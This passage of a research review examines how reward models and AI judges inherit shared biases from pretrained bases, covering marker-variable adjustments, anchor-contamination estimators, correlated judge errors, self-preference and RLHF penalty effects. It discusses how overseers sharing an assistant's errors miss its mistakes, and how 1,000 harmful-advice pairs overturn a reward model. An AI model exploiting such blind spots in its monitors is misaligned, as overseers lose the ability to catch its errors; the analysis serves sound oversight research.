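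The toy reward model has a similar limitation. Base A's leaning toward agency comes from the base and the data together, so it cannot affect a feature, such as formality, that never varies in the data. If the new head starts with random weights, the preferences of two models built on base A will match on formality only by chance. Across many such features, the correlation between the two models would be close to zero, even though both strongly favor agency.

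A low marker correlation is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has inherited little from its pretrained base. For example, a marker based on invented names might entirely miss the agency and communion leanings in Llama and Gemma.

### Different markers, different answers

Lindell and Whitney allow researchers who did not plan a marker variable to use the smallest positive correlation in their data instead. That correlation may be small by chance, so they also suggest alternatives, such as the second smallest. *A Critique of the Marker Variable Technique* (Sharma, Yetton and Crawford, 2010) applied six of these rules to up to 70 sets of results on the usefulness and use of software. Some studies lacked the data for all six rules, so the average observed correlation was 0.37 or 0.38, depending on the rule.

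| Correlation used as the marker | Average marker correlation | Average adjusted correlation | Significant results that became nonsignificant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest in the study | 0.11 | 0.29 | 21.5% |
| Second lowest in the study | 0.16 | 0.24 | 35.4% |
| Lowest involving usefulness | 0.18 | 0.22 | 40.0% |
| Second lowest involving usefulness | 0.28 | 0.09 | 60.0% |
| Lowest involving use | 0.16 | 0.25 | 27.7% |
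| Second lowest involving use | 0.24 | 0.16 | 46.2% |

Sharma and colleagues recommend the last rule because its result falls within the 0.15 to 0.20 range they had estimated by another technique. That technique was their own, so the match gives the rule only limited support. Their main finding, that a researcher can report a moderate relationship or almost none from the same data by choosing a different marker, doesn't depend on the rule.

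The same could happen with reward models. If invented names gave a marker correlation of 0.40, nonsense words 0.25 and word frequency 0.55, the target correlation of 0.70 would fall to 0.50, 0.60 or 0.33. Researchers should therefore fix the marker items before seeing any scores and report the result for every marker they tried. They have an advantage over survey researchers because a reward model can score thousands of extra items with little compute and without the fatigue that affects survey respondents.

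Survey researchers have often neglected these precautions. *Marker Variable Choice, Reporting, and Interpretation* (2015) reviewed 398 articles and 41 dissertations that used markers and found that researchers chose inappropriate markers, reported too little about how they chose and used them, and may have misjudged the effects of method variance. A study of reward models could avoid the reporting problem by publishing every marker item with its scores, but this would not make a badly chosen marker valid.

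Sharma and colleagues report that a 2009 simulation by Richardson, Simmering and Sturman also found the marker technique unreliable, and that the three advised against using it. The same simulation tested a factor model that has no marker and estimates the method's influence from the target measures alone. According to Podsakoff and colleagues, that model correctly identified whether method variance was present in only about 41 percent of cases.

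Researchers can plant a leaning in a real base model instead of only simulating one, as Christian and colleagues did with authority words in Gemma. To test a marker, researchers could fine-tune a base to prefer certain invented names and certain values, then train reward models from both the original and the altered base. The marker correlation should be higher for the altered base, and the adjustment should remove the agreement that the planted values added. If the adjustment removed much more or much less than that, researchers could not trust it on leanings of unknown size.

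### How common is method variance?

Survey researchers disagree about whether common method variance is a serious problem. Podsakoff and colleagues acknowledge that some call it exaggerated or even an urban legend. Malhotra, Kim and Patil argued for the milder view in *Common Method Variance in IS Research* (2006). They used the marker technique to reanalyze 216 published correlations from information systems research, and estimated that method variance inflated them by about 0.10 or less. Most of the significant results remained significant.

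Sharma and colleagues applied their six rules to the same 19 studies. The average correlation of 0.33 fell by 0.05 under the most lenient rule and by 0.17 under the strictest, so the reassuring estimate depends partly on the choice of marker. They also cite an analysis of multitrait-multimethod data in which shared methods had inflated all 316 correlations examined.

Podsakoff and colleagues criticize more recent studies that found little method bias for relying heavily on techniques that detect it poorly. They also surveyed reviews covering almost 13,000 articles and found that, on average, nearly 70 percent of studies used designs susceptible to method bias. But a study with a susceptible design may still be unbiased, so this figure does not settle the dispute either.

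The same dispute could easily arise over reward models. A developer who finds a marker correlation of 0.05 might conclude that the base has little influence, when the marker was insensitive to that influence.

### Using a marker as a warning sign

A high marker correlation is more informative than a low one. If people are indifferent between the options and the preference data contain no pattern, but two reward models still agree, something other than the labelers' values is affecting their scores. The cause could be the base's associations or a shared training recipe. Either way, the developer has a reason to investigate, even if the adjusted correlation is too uncertain to report.

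Someone with only one reward model can run a simpler version by comparing, for each marker pair, the gap in the reward model's scores with the gap in the base model's log probabilities. A clear positive correlation would suggest that the reward model favors whatever its base was already more likely to write. A lack of correlation would not rule out inheritance, because the reward model's new head can use parts of the base's internal state that have little effect on those probabilities.

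The size of the gaps on marker items also matters. Suppose a reward model scores Tavoren 0.2 points above Melkist and a developer trains an assistant with β at 0.05. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of writing Tavoren rather than Melkist by e^4, or about 55. An assistant that started out equally likely to write either name would choose Tavoren 98 percent of the time, even though no labeler had ever preferred it.

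## Can a bias shared by every base model be detected?

Comparing reward models with one another cannot reveal a bias that they all share. Detecting it requires an outside reference, such as human ratings of the same responses, and this also fails if the reference has the same bias.

In the multitrait-multimethod example, reward models that shared neither base nor preference data still correlated at 0.30. Let t be the quality of a response and c a bias common to all the models. If the two are independent,

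correlation = var(t) + var(c) = 0.30.

The correlation gives only the sum of the contributions from quality and shared bias. Quality could account for all of the 0.30, or for 0.10 with bias accounting for the other 0.20. Adding another base with the same bias would not help, because it would also correlate at 0.30 with the others. Statisticians call this an identification problem because both explanations predict the same correlations, however many responses the models score.

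A bias shared by every base model is plausible because most of them learn from overlapping web text. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models penalized expressions of uncertainty, which may be one such bias.

### Consistency and shared errors

A judge's internal consistency cannot replace an anchor. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

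Yet Haiku was lenient, marking 10.4 percent of missing claims as present but only 0.1 percent of present claims as missing. KR-20 did not reveal this leniency. In simulations with Haiku's overall error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

Questions with known answers allow a better test. Shared errors are more informative than shared correct answers, because a question has one right answer but many possible wrong ones. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for shared errors in 18 language models from six families. Its main index measures how often two models fail the same question beyond what the question's difficulty would predict, and gives easy questions more weight. Judges tended to endorse too many answers from models whose errors resembled their own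 (a correlation of 0.51).

This index can find errors that some models share, but not an error common to all of them. It defines a question's difficulty as the proportion of the other models that fail it. If every model fails a question, it counts as maximally hard and gets a weight of zero. The answer key is an anchor that would still reveal the error, but most preference data have no such key.

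### Human references can contain the same bias

Suppose people rate the responses on the same scale as the reward models, and their errors are unrelated to the models' bias. The covariance between their ratings and a reward model's scores is then var(t). Subtracting it from the covariance between two reward models leaves var(c).

People may make the same mistakes as reward models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human judgment is an unreliable gold standard, partly because people also defer to apparent authority and overlook misinformation. A fake citation could therefore lead both people and reward models to score a response higher.

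Models can also influence the ratings directly. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowd workers labeled quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, and others saw none. Workers adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. The language models scored significantly higher when evaluated against these labels, although their answers were the same. The suggestions saved no time, but they made workers more confident.

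Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers used language models, without being asked to, when summarizing research abstracts. The figure may not apply to preference labels, because choosing between two responses takes less writing than summarizing.

Statistical tests of whether a model can replace a human annotator do not detect a bias that the model shares with people. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement among three people's labels, then replaces one person's label with a model's and checks that agreement does not fall by more than a small margin. On an image dataset with known correct labels, the test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. But a shared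 bias also keeps agreement high, and Omar and colleagues describe this as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations.

### Estimating how contaminated an anchor is

Sunkavalli proposes estimating an anchor's contamination instead of assuming that there is none. The method was designed for panels of AI judges, but reward models could take the judges' place. Judge j gives a response the score

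J_j = t + c + e_j,

where e_j is that judge's own error. Anchor k gives it

A_k = t + λ_k · c + u_k,

where u_k is the anchor's own error and λ_k is the amount of the shared bias it contains. A clean anchor has a λ of 0, and an anchor as biased as the judges has a λ of 1. All the errors are independent of one another and of t and c.

Suppose quality has a variance of 0.50 and the shared bias a variance of 0.40. There are two anchors, expert ratings with a λ of 0.25 and crowd ratings with a λ of 0.50. A researcher would observe these covariances:

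| Pair | Symbol | Quality + shared bias | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | K | 0.50 + 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Judge and experts | M₁ | 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Judge and crowd | M₂ | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Experts and crowd | P | 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.40 | 0.55 |

To recover the variance of quality, subtract it from each covariance, which leaves only the part due to bias. The bias parts of K and P multiply to λ₁λ₂ · var(c)², and so do those of M₁ and M₂. Therefore

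(K − var(t)) · (P − var(t)) = (M₁ − var(t)) · (M₂ − var(t)).

The squared terms cancel when we multiply this out, leaving

var(t) = (K · P − M₁ · M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

In the example, this is (0.495 − 0.420) / (1.45 − 1.30) = 0.075 / 0.15 = 0.50, the correct value. The shared bias is then 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and the experts' λ is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.25.

A researcher who assumed that the expert ratings were free of the shared bias would take their covariance with the judges, 0.60, as the variance of quality. They would then estimate the shared bias at 0.30 instead of 0.40 and the crowd's λ at 0.33 instead of 0.50. Sunkavalli simulated this kind of error, defining contamination as the correlation between an anchor's errors and the shared bias. One anchor had a true contamination of 0.5, and the other was assumed to be clean. As the second anchor's actual contamination rose from 0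 to 0.6, the estimate for the first fell from 0.50 to about zero.

The formula fails if either anchor is as biased as the judges (λ = 1), because its denominator, var(c) · (1 − λ₁) · (1 − λ₂), is then zero. Labels copied from the models' own suggestions would have a λ close to 1, where small errors in the covariances cause large errors in the estimates.

### When bias counts as quality

Now add a second bias, with a variance of 0.20, that affects the judges, the experts and the crowd equally. Every covariance in the table rises by 0.20, and the formula gives

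(1.10 × 0.75 − 0.80 × 0.90) / (1.10 + 0.75 − 0.80 − 0.90) = 0.105 / 0.15 = 0.70.

The formula's quality estimate includes the entire bias. Sunkavalli proves that this always happens when a factor affects judges and anchors equally. The estimates of the anchors' contamination stay correct, so the researcher gets no sign that the quality estimate is too high.

Whether a shared bias is an error depends on what the reward model is for. If people and models both favor a confident tone, a reward model meant to predict human preference should reward it. If the developer instead wants scores that track accuracy, rewarding that tone is an error. Comparing the scores with human preferences would not reveal this error, so the developer would need to test the reward model on questions with checkable answers.

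### Comparing only across families

The formula also assumes that judges share only quality and the common bias, but judges from the same model family probably share more. If each family has its own bias with a variance of 0.15, two judges from one family have a covariance of 1.05 instead of 0.90. Putting 1.05 into the formula gives 0.525 for quality and 0.525 for the shared bias. The crowd's λ then comes out at 0.33 instead of 0.50, which makes the crowd ratings look less biased than they are.

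The remedy is to calculate K only from pairs of judges in different families. Those pairs do not share a family bias, so their covariance is still 0.90 and the original formula works. In Sunkavalli's simulations, where an anchor's true contamination was 0.7, the unblocked estimate fell from 0.697 to 0.650 as the family bias grew, while the family-blocked estimate stayed at 0.696 or 0.697.

This version suits reward models because their developers usually name the base, so researchers can group models by base without guessing. The difference between the covariance of models that share a base and that of models with different bases measures the part of the inherited prior that varies by base. The anchors then help separate the remaining covariance into quality and shared bias. Reward models trained on the same preference data also share that dataset's quirks, so K should be estimated only from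 pairs that differ in both base and data.

Family blocking doesn't help with an extra bias that affects all judges but neither anchor. In a simulation, such a bias lowered the estimate of an anchor's contamination from 0.70 to 0.57. Sunkavalli advises against using the method when all judges use the same prompt template, which could create such a bias. For reward models, a shared training recipe might have the same effect.

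### Neither real panel passed the check

Neither of Sunkavalli's real panels had the equal covariances that the model predicts. A panel should meet this condition before anyone applies the formula. In one panel, three people rated 431 stories for coherence, and their covariances varied by 0.589 relative to the average, above the threshold of 0.247. In the other, six AI judges from different providers scored 499 answers to math and science questions, and their covariances varied by 0.175, above the threshold of 0.064.

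The AI panel also shows what happens if a researcher ignores the check. Sunkavalli created three artificial anchors for it with known contamination:

| Planted contamination | Estimate from the raw scores | Estimate after rescaling the judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.887 | 0.024 |
| 0.4 | 0.960 | 0.268 |
| 0.7 | 1.026 | 0.558 |

The raw estimates are useless, and the last one is outside the possible range for a correlation. Rescaling each judge by how strongly its scores followed the correct answers put the anchors in the right order, but the interval for the middle anchor ran from −0.56 to 0.71, and the panel still failed the check. The rescaling also required the correct answers, which the method is supposed to do without. Nobody has yet validly applied the estimator to a real panel.

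Reward models would probably fail the check too. Their raw scales are arbitrary, and standardizing the scores equalizes their variance but not how strongly each model's scores follow quality. A factor model can let that strength differ between judges, but when Sunkavalli fitted one to the six AI judges, it did not recover the planted contamination. Passing would be limited evidence, because with 500 items the check rarely detects small differences between judges.

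If judges and anchors all use ordinal ratings, such as one to five stars, no number of anchors can identify the contamination, because stars give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Sunkavalli constructed two cases with identical correlations in which an anchor's contamination was 0.30 in one and 0.80 in the other. Contamination can be estimated with ordinal judges if at least three anchors are finely scored. Neither result covers reward models, which are finely scored themselves but often have ordinal human ratings as anchors.

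### Separating quality from bias without an anchor

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) combines the scores of several AI judges without requiring an anchor. It assumes that several hidden factors influence the scores. One is quality, and the others are confounders, such as a preference for long answers. The simpler version, CARE-SVD, starts with the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how each pair of judges is related after accounting for the others. It splits this matrix into a part for direct links between particular judges and a part that comes from the hidden factors. It then treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights the judges accordingly.

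That last step assumes the answer to the identification problem, because if all the judges share a strong bias, the strongest factor may be that bias. Zhao and colleagues simulated a case where eight of every twelve judge features depended only on a confounder, and CARE-SVD's accuracy fell toward chance as the confounder grew stronger. A more elaborate version, CARE-Tensor, stayed accurate, but they had given it the correct grouping of the features and a few labeled examples to show which factor was quality.

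CARE often works well on real data. One of its two versions was the most accurate method on five of six classification and preference datasets, and CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical ratings. The largest reduction in error was on UltraFeedback, where error was 26.8 percent lower than with majority voting and about 9 percent lower than with averaging the judges' scores. On Stanford's collection of human preferences, CARE-SVD got 54.3 percent of pairs right, while averaging got 63.4 percent and CARE-Tensor got 69.5 percent.

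These figures measure closeness to reference labels, which may share the judges' biases. UltraFeedback's ratings come partly from GPT-4, so some of CARE's success there may reflect agreement with another language model. The researchers also chose CARE's settings by their performance on 15 percent of each dataset, so the reference labels partly influenced the method.

Another of their experiments added two human raters and two simple programs to ten AI judges. The strongest factor, which they interpret as quality, had a loading of 0.80 for Mistral 7B and about 0.71 for two other AI judges, but only 0.34 for each human rater. The program that scored answers by length had a loading of 0.10, so the factor is not just length. The low human loadings could mean that the human ratings were noisy, or that the factor consists partly of something the AI judges share and people do not. The second explanation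 is fairly likely because ten of the fourteen raters are language models.

Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to choose the right factor when the strongest one may not be quality. Unlike Sunkavalli's method, theirs treats those ratings as trustworthy and cannot estimate their contamination. *JABER* (2026) applies a related idea to checking existing labels. It jointly models whether a label is correct and any persistent bias that people and AI judges share.

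### Ten reward models and 1.8 million human votes

Christian and colleagues compared their ten published reward models with human rankings from outside AI research. The rankings came from EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and choose which they rank higher. The site converts their choices into Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. The researchers collected about 1.8 million votes by 12,515 users on about 7,500 items, then had each reward model score the same items as answers to the question "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

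The reward models agreed with one another more than with the human ranking, as they would if they shared a bias. The average Kendall's τ was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the human ranking. This means that two models put about 78 percent of pairs in the same order, while a model and the human ranking did so for about 65 percent.

A noisy human ranking could also produce this result. A rough calculation, not from the study, shows how noisy the ranking would have to be. If the scores follow bell curves, the two values of τ correspond to ordinary correlations of about 0.76 and 0.44. If the models shared no bias, about 25 percent of the variation in the human ranking (0.44² / 0.76) would reflect what they measure. Chance seems unlikely to explain the other 75 percent, since the average item appeared in 479 comparisons, although a few appeared in only six.

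Some of the largest disagreements suggest what the models have in common:

| Item | Human rank | Models' average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 47.5 | 633.5 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 202.5 | 6,591 |

The models favored emotional concepts instead, and five of the ten put "Unconditional love" first. Christian and colleagues suggest that learning about value only from language may leave models with blind spots about physical experience. They suspect that the results for the last two items are a side effect of training for harmlessness. Part of the shared bias may therefore come from similar preference data rather than from the bases. The comparison cannot separate the two sources because it covers only finished reward models.

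EloEverything votes are probably less contaminated by language model output than paid annotations, because volunteers who click on one of two pictures have little reason to ask a model for help. But the votes do not measure quite what the reward models were asked to judge. People saw images, and "which do you rank higher?" can mean importance as easily as greatness, which might be why the universe came first. The volunteers are also unlikely to represent the general population, and researchers cannot correct for this without data on individual users. The gap between 0.55 and 0.29 is therefore a reason to suspect a shared bias, but it does not measure the size of that bias.

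Researchers could run a better test by adding a second anchor, a representative sample of people who answer the reward models' exact question without images or AI assistance. This crowd's errors would need to be independent of the experts' errors, because an error that only the two groups share would inflate the variance of quality in Sunkavalli's formula. In the earlier example, an error that added 0.10 to the covariance between experts and crowd would raise the estimated variance of quality from 0.50 to 0.66.

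## What does this mean for overseeing AI systems?

Oversight is weaker when the overseer and the system it checks have inherited the same errors from pretraining. If an assistant and a reward model share a base that learned a popular misconception, the assistant is likely to repeat it and the reward model is likely to score that answer highly.

A rough calculation shows how much correlated mistakes can matter. Suppose an assistant and its overseer each get 20 percent of questions wrong, and the overseer misses the assistant's error on any question the overseer would also have got wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the overseer misses 20 percent of the assistant's errors. If their mistakes correlate at 0.39, both are wrong on 0.2² + 0.39 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 10.2 percent of questions, so the overseer misses about half of the assistant's errors. An accuracy test would not reveal the difference,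 because the overseer is 80 percent accurate in both cases.

### Reward models and AI judges

The 0.39 figure comes from research on AI judges, as does most of the evidence on shared errors. An AI judge is a language model prompted to give a verdict, such as which of two answers is better. It needs no preference training for the task, and a new prompt can change how it judges. A reward model normally gets no instructions about how to judge, and its score comes from a head trained on preference pairs.

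Preference training seems to change a reward model more than it changes a language model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained both kinds of model from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same 1,000 pairs of answers, which favored harmful medical advice. The reward model then scored the harmful answer higher in 97 percent of pairs about legal questions. The language model gave the harmful answer a higher probability in 15 percent of these pairs before training, 42 percent after supervised training, and 70 percent after DPO.

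The researchers also trained both kinds of model on financial advice and tested them all on seven topics. In 13 of the 14 combinations of training and test topic, the reward model preferred the harmful answer more often than the language model did after either kind of training. The exception was relationship advice after the medical training. The comparison is inexact because people don't ask a language model to rank answers by probability. But it suggests a language model judge may keep more of its base model's tendencies than a reward model trained on many relevant pairs.

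At least one finding about judges also applies to reward models. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model. Studies of judges therefore give a reasonable idea of which problems to look for in reward models, but a poor estimate of how large those problems are.

### Nine judges and about two votes

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked them whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and a judge counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The correlation (φ) between two judges' errors averaged 0.391.

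The number of independent votes that a panel is worth follows from the variance of an average. If k votes each have variance v and every two of them correlate at φ, their average has a variance of v · (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. The average of n independent votes has a variance of v / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18.

Five such judges are already worth 1.95 votes, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

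The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and its best single member was right on 71.8 percent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would together have been right on about 94 percent. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges.

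Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. Kohli also had the judges choose the better of two responses from RewardBench, a task close to a reward model's job, and the nine judges were worth 1.99 votes.

Choosing judges from different families made little difference. Judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 independent votes. Family mattered more on RewardBench, where the within-family and between-family correlations differed by 0.11.

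### Judges favor models that make the same mistakes

The correlation φ treats two models as alike whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that avoids this, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

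Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. Suppose each question has four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 0.8. They would agree by chance on the correct option with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and on the same wrong option with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 = 0.013, for a total of 0.653. If they actually agree 75 percent of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28. Unrelated models would score 0, and the maximum is 1.

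Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Accuracy could explain part of this, because accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble capable judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, getting 51 percent right compared with 41 percent for the small Qwen model.

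This can happen without favoritism. A judge without an answer key compares a response with the answer it would give, so it will accept a wrong answer if it would make the same mistake. The effect on oversight is the same, since the judge is most lenient on the mistakes it is least able to detect.

The problem may grow as models improve. Among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more accurate ones had more similar errors, even though Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models from other developers. Harder questions explained little of this trend. Errors in the answer key could explain some of it, because capable models would all be marked wrong on the same mislabeled questions. The study cannot show that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without changing its abilities.

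### Do judges favor their own answers?

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much judges favor their own writing. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models answer 100 questions and then choose between their own answers and others that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as about equal in quality. The researchers took the rate at which a model chose its own answer and subtracted the rate at which it chose a designated answer when comparing answers from two other models.

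The difference ranged from +0.307 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models significantly favored their own answers, and nine significantly favored other models' answers. The subtraction probably fails to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, because every answer in a comparison between other models can be the designated one, so these preferences average out of the baseline. A judge that prefers bullet points and uses them would still appear to favor itself.

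Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most measured self-preference comes from the judge's uncertainty about which answer is right. A model that got a question wrong often can't tell which of two answers is right, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge chose the substitute. On average, the rate at which it did so accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

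Some self-preference remained, and in one model family, Qwen 2.5, it grew with size. On a set of open-ended requests, the excess preference for the judge's own inferior answers was 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B.

A wrong answer that the judge approves does the same harm whether the cause is self-preference or uncertainty, but the remedies differ. Using a judge from another model family would solve self-preference, but for uncertainty, overseers would need a judge that can answer the questions the first one fails.

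Newer models also judge responses from their own family more leniently. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both as judges and as models under test. After the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, judges were modestly less likely to call a response from their own family unacceptable. The effect did not change which models were rated safer. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study of four model families in which answers from the judge's family gained 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though no judge scored its own answers.

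In that paper's own experiments, models showed no detectable preference for their own text, but they shared a preference for model-written text in general. If reward models also have this preference, changing the pretrained base would not remove it.

### How the choice of judge affects rankings

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models judged their own and one another's answers to 80 two-part questions. With one judge and one answer per question, the choice of judge accounted for more than 94 percent of the variance in a model's benchmark score. Three different models came first, depending on the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it was the judge but came last in the average of all five judges.

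The 94 percent overstates the problem for reward models. Much of it comes from some judges being lenient to everyone, and a reward model's general leniency cancels out when a developer compares answers to the same prompt. The ranking can still change when judges favor different answers.

Zhu and colleagues reduce the effect by rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. With five judgments per question, a single judge chosen at random picked a different winner from the full panel 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for rotating judges. Rotation requires no more judgments than using one judge. But it only approximates the panel's average, so any bias the judges all share remains.

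### How the prior enters twice

In reinforcement learning, a pretrained base can influence the assistant through the reward and through the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this penalty passes on the starting model's bias even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

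Take two possible answers to a prompt. The formula for the best possible policy implies that

log-odds in the trained assistant = log-odds in the starting model + (difference in reward) / β.

Suppose people prefer the first answer by 60 to 40. A perfect reward model gives it a lead of ln(60/40), or 0.41. Now suppose that the base leans toward the first answer, so the starting model favors it by 80 to 20 and a reward model built on the same base favors it by 70 to 30. With β = 1, the trained assistant would choose the first answer this often:

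| | Neutral starting model | Starting model leans 80 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reward model | 60% | 86% |
| Reward model leans 70 to 30 | 70% | 90% |

With a smaller β, the reward matters much more. The reward model's lead for the first answer is ln(70/30), or 0.85, of which 0.44 is inherited. At β = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, the inherited part adds 0.44 / 0.05 = 8.8 to the log-odds, while the starting model adds only ln 4, or 1.4. If people instead preferred the second answer by 60 to 40, the inherited lean would slightly outweigh their preference. The reward model would score the two answers almost equally, and the trained assistant would choose the first answer 89 percent of the time.

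Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards varied answers. In the ideal case, the assistant then gives each answer with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the answer's reward, and the starting model has no effect. In practice, the new term made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce nonsense. The researchers therefore applied it only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model, which gives that model some influence again.

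This version reduced the divergence between the assistant's preferences and the reward model's by 29 percent for Llama 2 7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. It does not correct leanings in the reward model itself. Christian and colleagues likewise argue that research on the penalty addresses only half the problem.

### Using a different base for the overseer

An overseer with a different base has its own inherited prior, which may offset the assistant's or add to it. The best evidence that such differences help comes from Goel and colleagues, who trained larger models on labels from smaller ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the larger model's accuracy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points from 75.1 percent. It improved more when the two models had made different mistakes beforehand. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling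 for the difference in accuracy.

In reinforcement learning, an assistant can improve less when its reward model has a different base. An assistant built on Tulu 3 8B SFT improved much less when its reward model came from a differently tuned version of Llama. All the reward models in that test used the assistant's tokenizer, because Malik and colleagues considered using different tokenizers too complicated to implement. The effect of a reward model from an unrelated family is therefore unknown.

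Since the same reward models did well at choosing among finished answers, developers could sensibly train the assistant with a reward model from its own family and check the results with one from another. The second model cannot prevent the first from introducing bad behavior, but it may detect it before release.

Developers should choose that second model by measuring its errors, because a model's family is a weak guide to its independence. By the formula above, halving the average correlation between nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would make them equivalent to 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Averaging reward models from separate pretraining runs also helps somewhat, as Eisenstein and colleagues found, but it does not help against a bias that most of them share.

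### Collecting more preference data

More preference data can reduce a leaning that a reward model inherits from its pretrained base, but its effect depends on the base. About 100,000 preference pairs narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma but not the gap with Qwen.

Yang and colleagues assume that human annotation takes two to three minutes per answer and costs $25 an hour. At that rate, one label for each of 100,000 pairs would cost roughly $83,000 to $125,000, while three labels for each of 1,000 pairs would cost $2,500 to $3,750. Comparing two answers may take longer than rating one, so these estimates are probably low.

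A small, targeted set of preference pairs looks like a better choice if the developer knows which leaning to correct. The experiment with harmful advice shows that 1,000 pairs can overturn a reward model's judgment, even on topics outside the training data. This also makes targeted data risky, because a set that corrects one leaning could shift others. A developer should therefore test the reward model on unrelated topics before and after adding the pairs.

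Prompting is easier but less effective. Yang and colleagues asked judges to compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5 percent. Most reward models have no judging prompt to change. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did try to steer reward models toward the views of particular groups by prompting them, but found that prompting alone was not enough.

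### Changing the pretraining data

Changing the pretraining data would address an inherited leaning at its source and could affect both the assistant and the reward model. Christian and colleagues cite studies in which filtering this data made language models less vulnerable to attacks, and one in which including human preferences in pretraining worked better than adding them afterward. But none of these studies tested whether the changes carry over to a reward model's values, which Christian and colleagues leave to future work.

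Filtering the pretraining data is by far the most expensive option, because it means pretraining a new base. Developers who download a base cannot do it. It is also unclear what to filter. Removing instructions for weapons is a well-defined task, but no particular set of documents makes a model prefer "freedom" to "love". If a difference arises in instruction tuning, as the gap in safety scores between Llama and Qwen seems to, revising that stage would be much cheaper.

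### Sending disagreements to people

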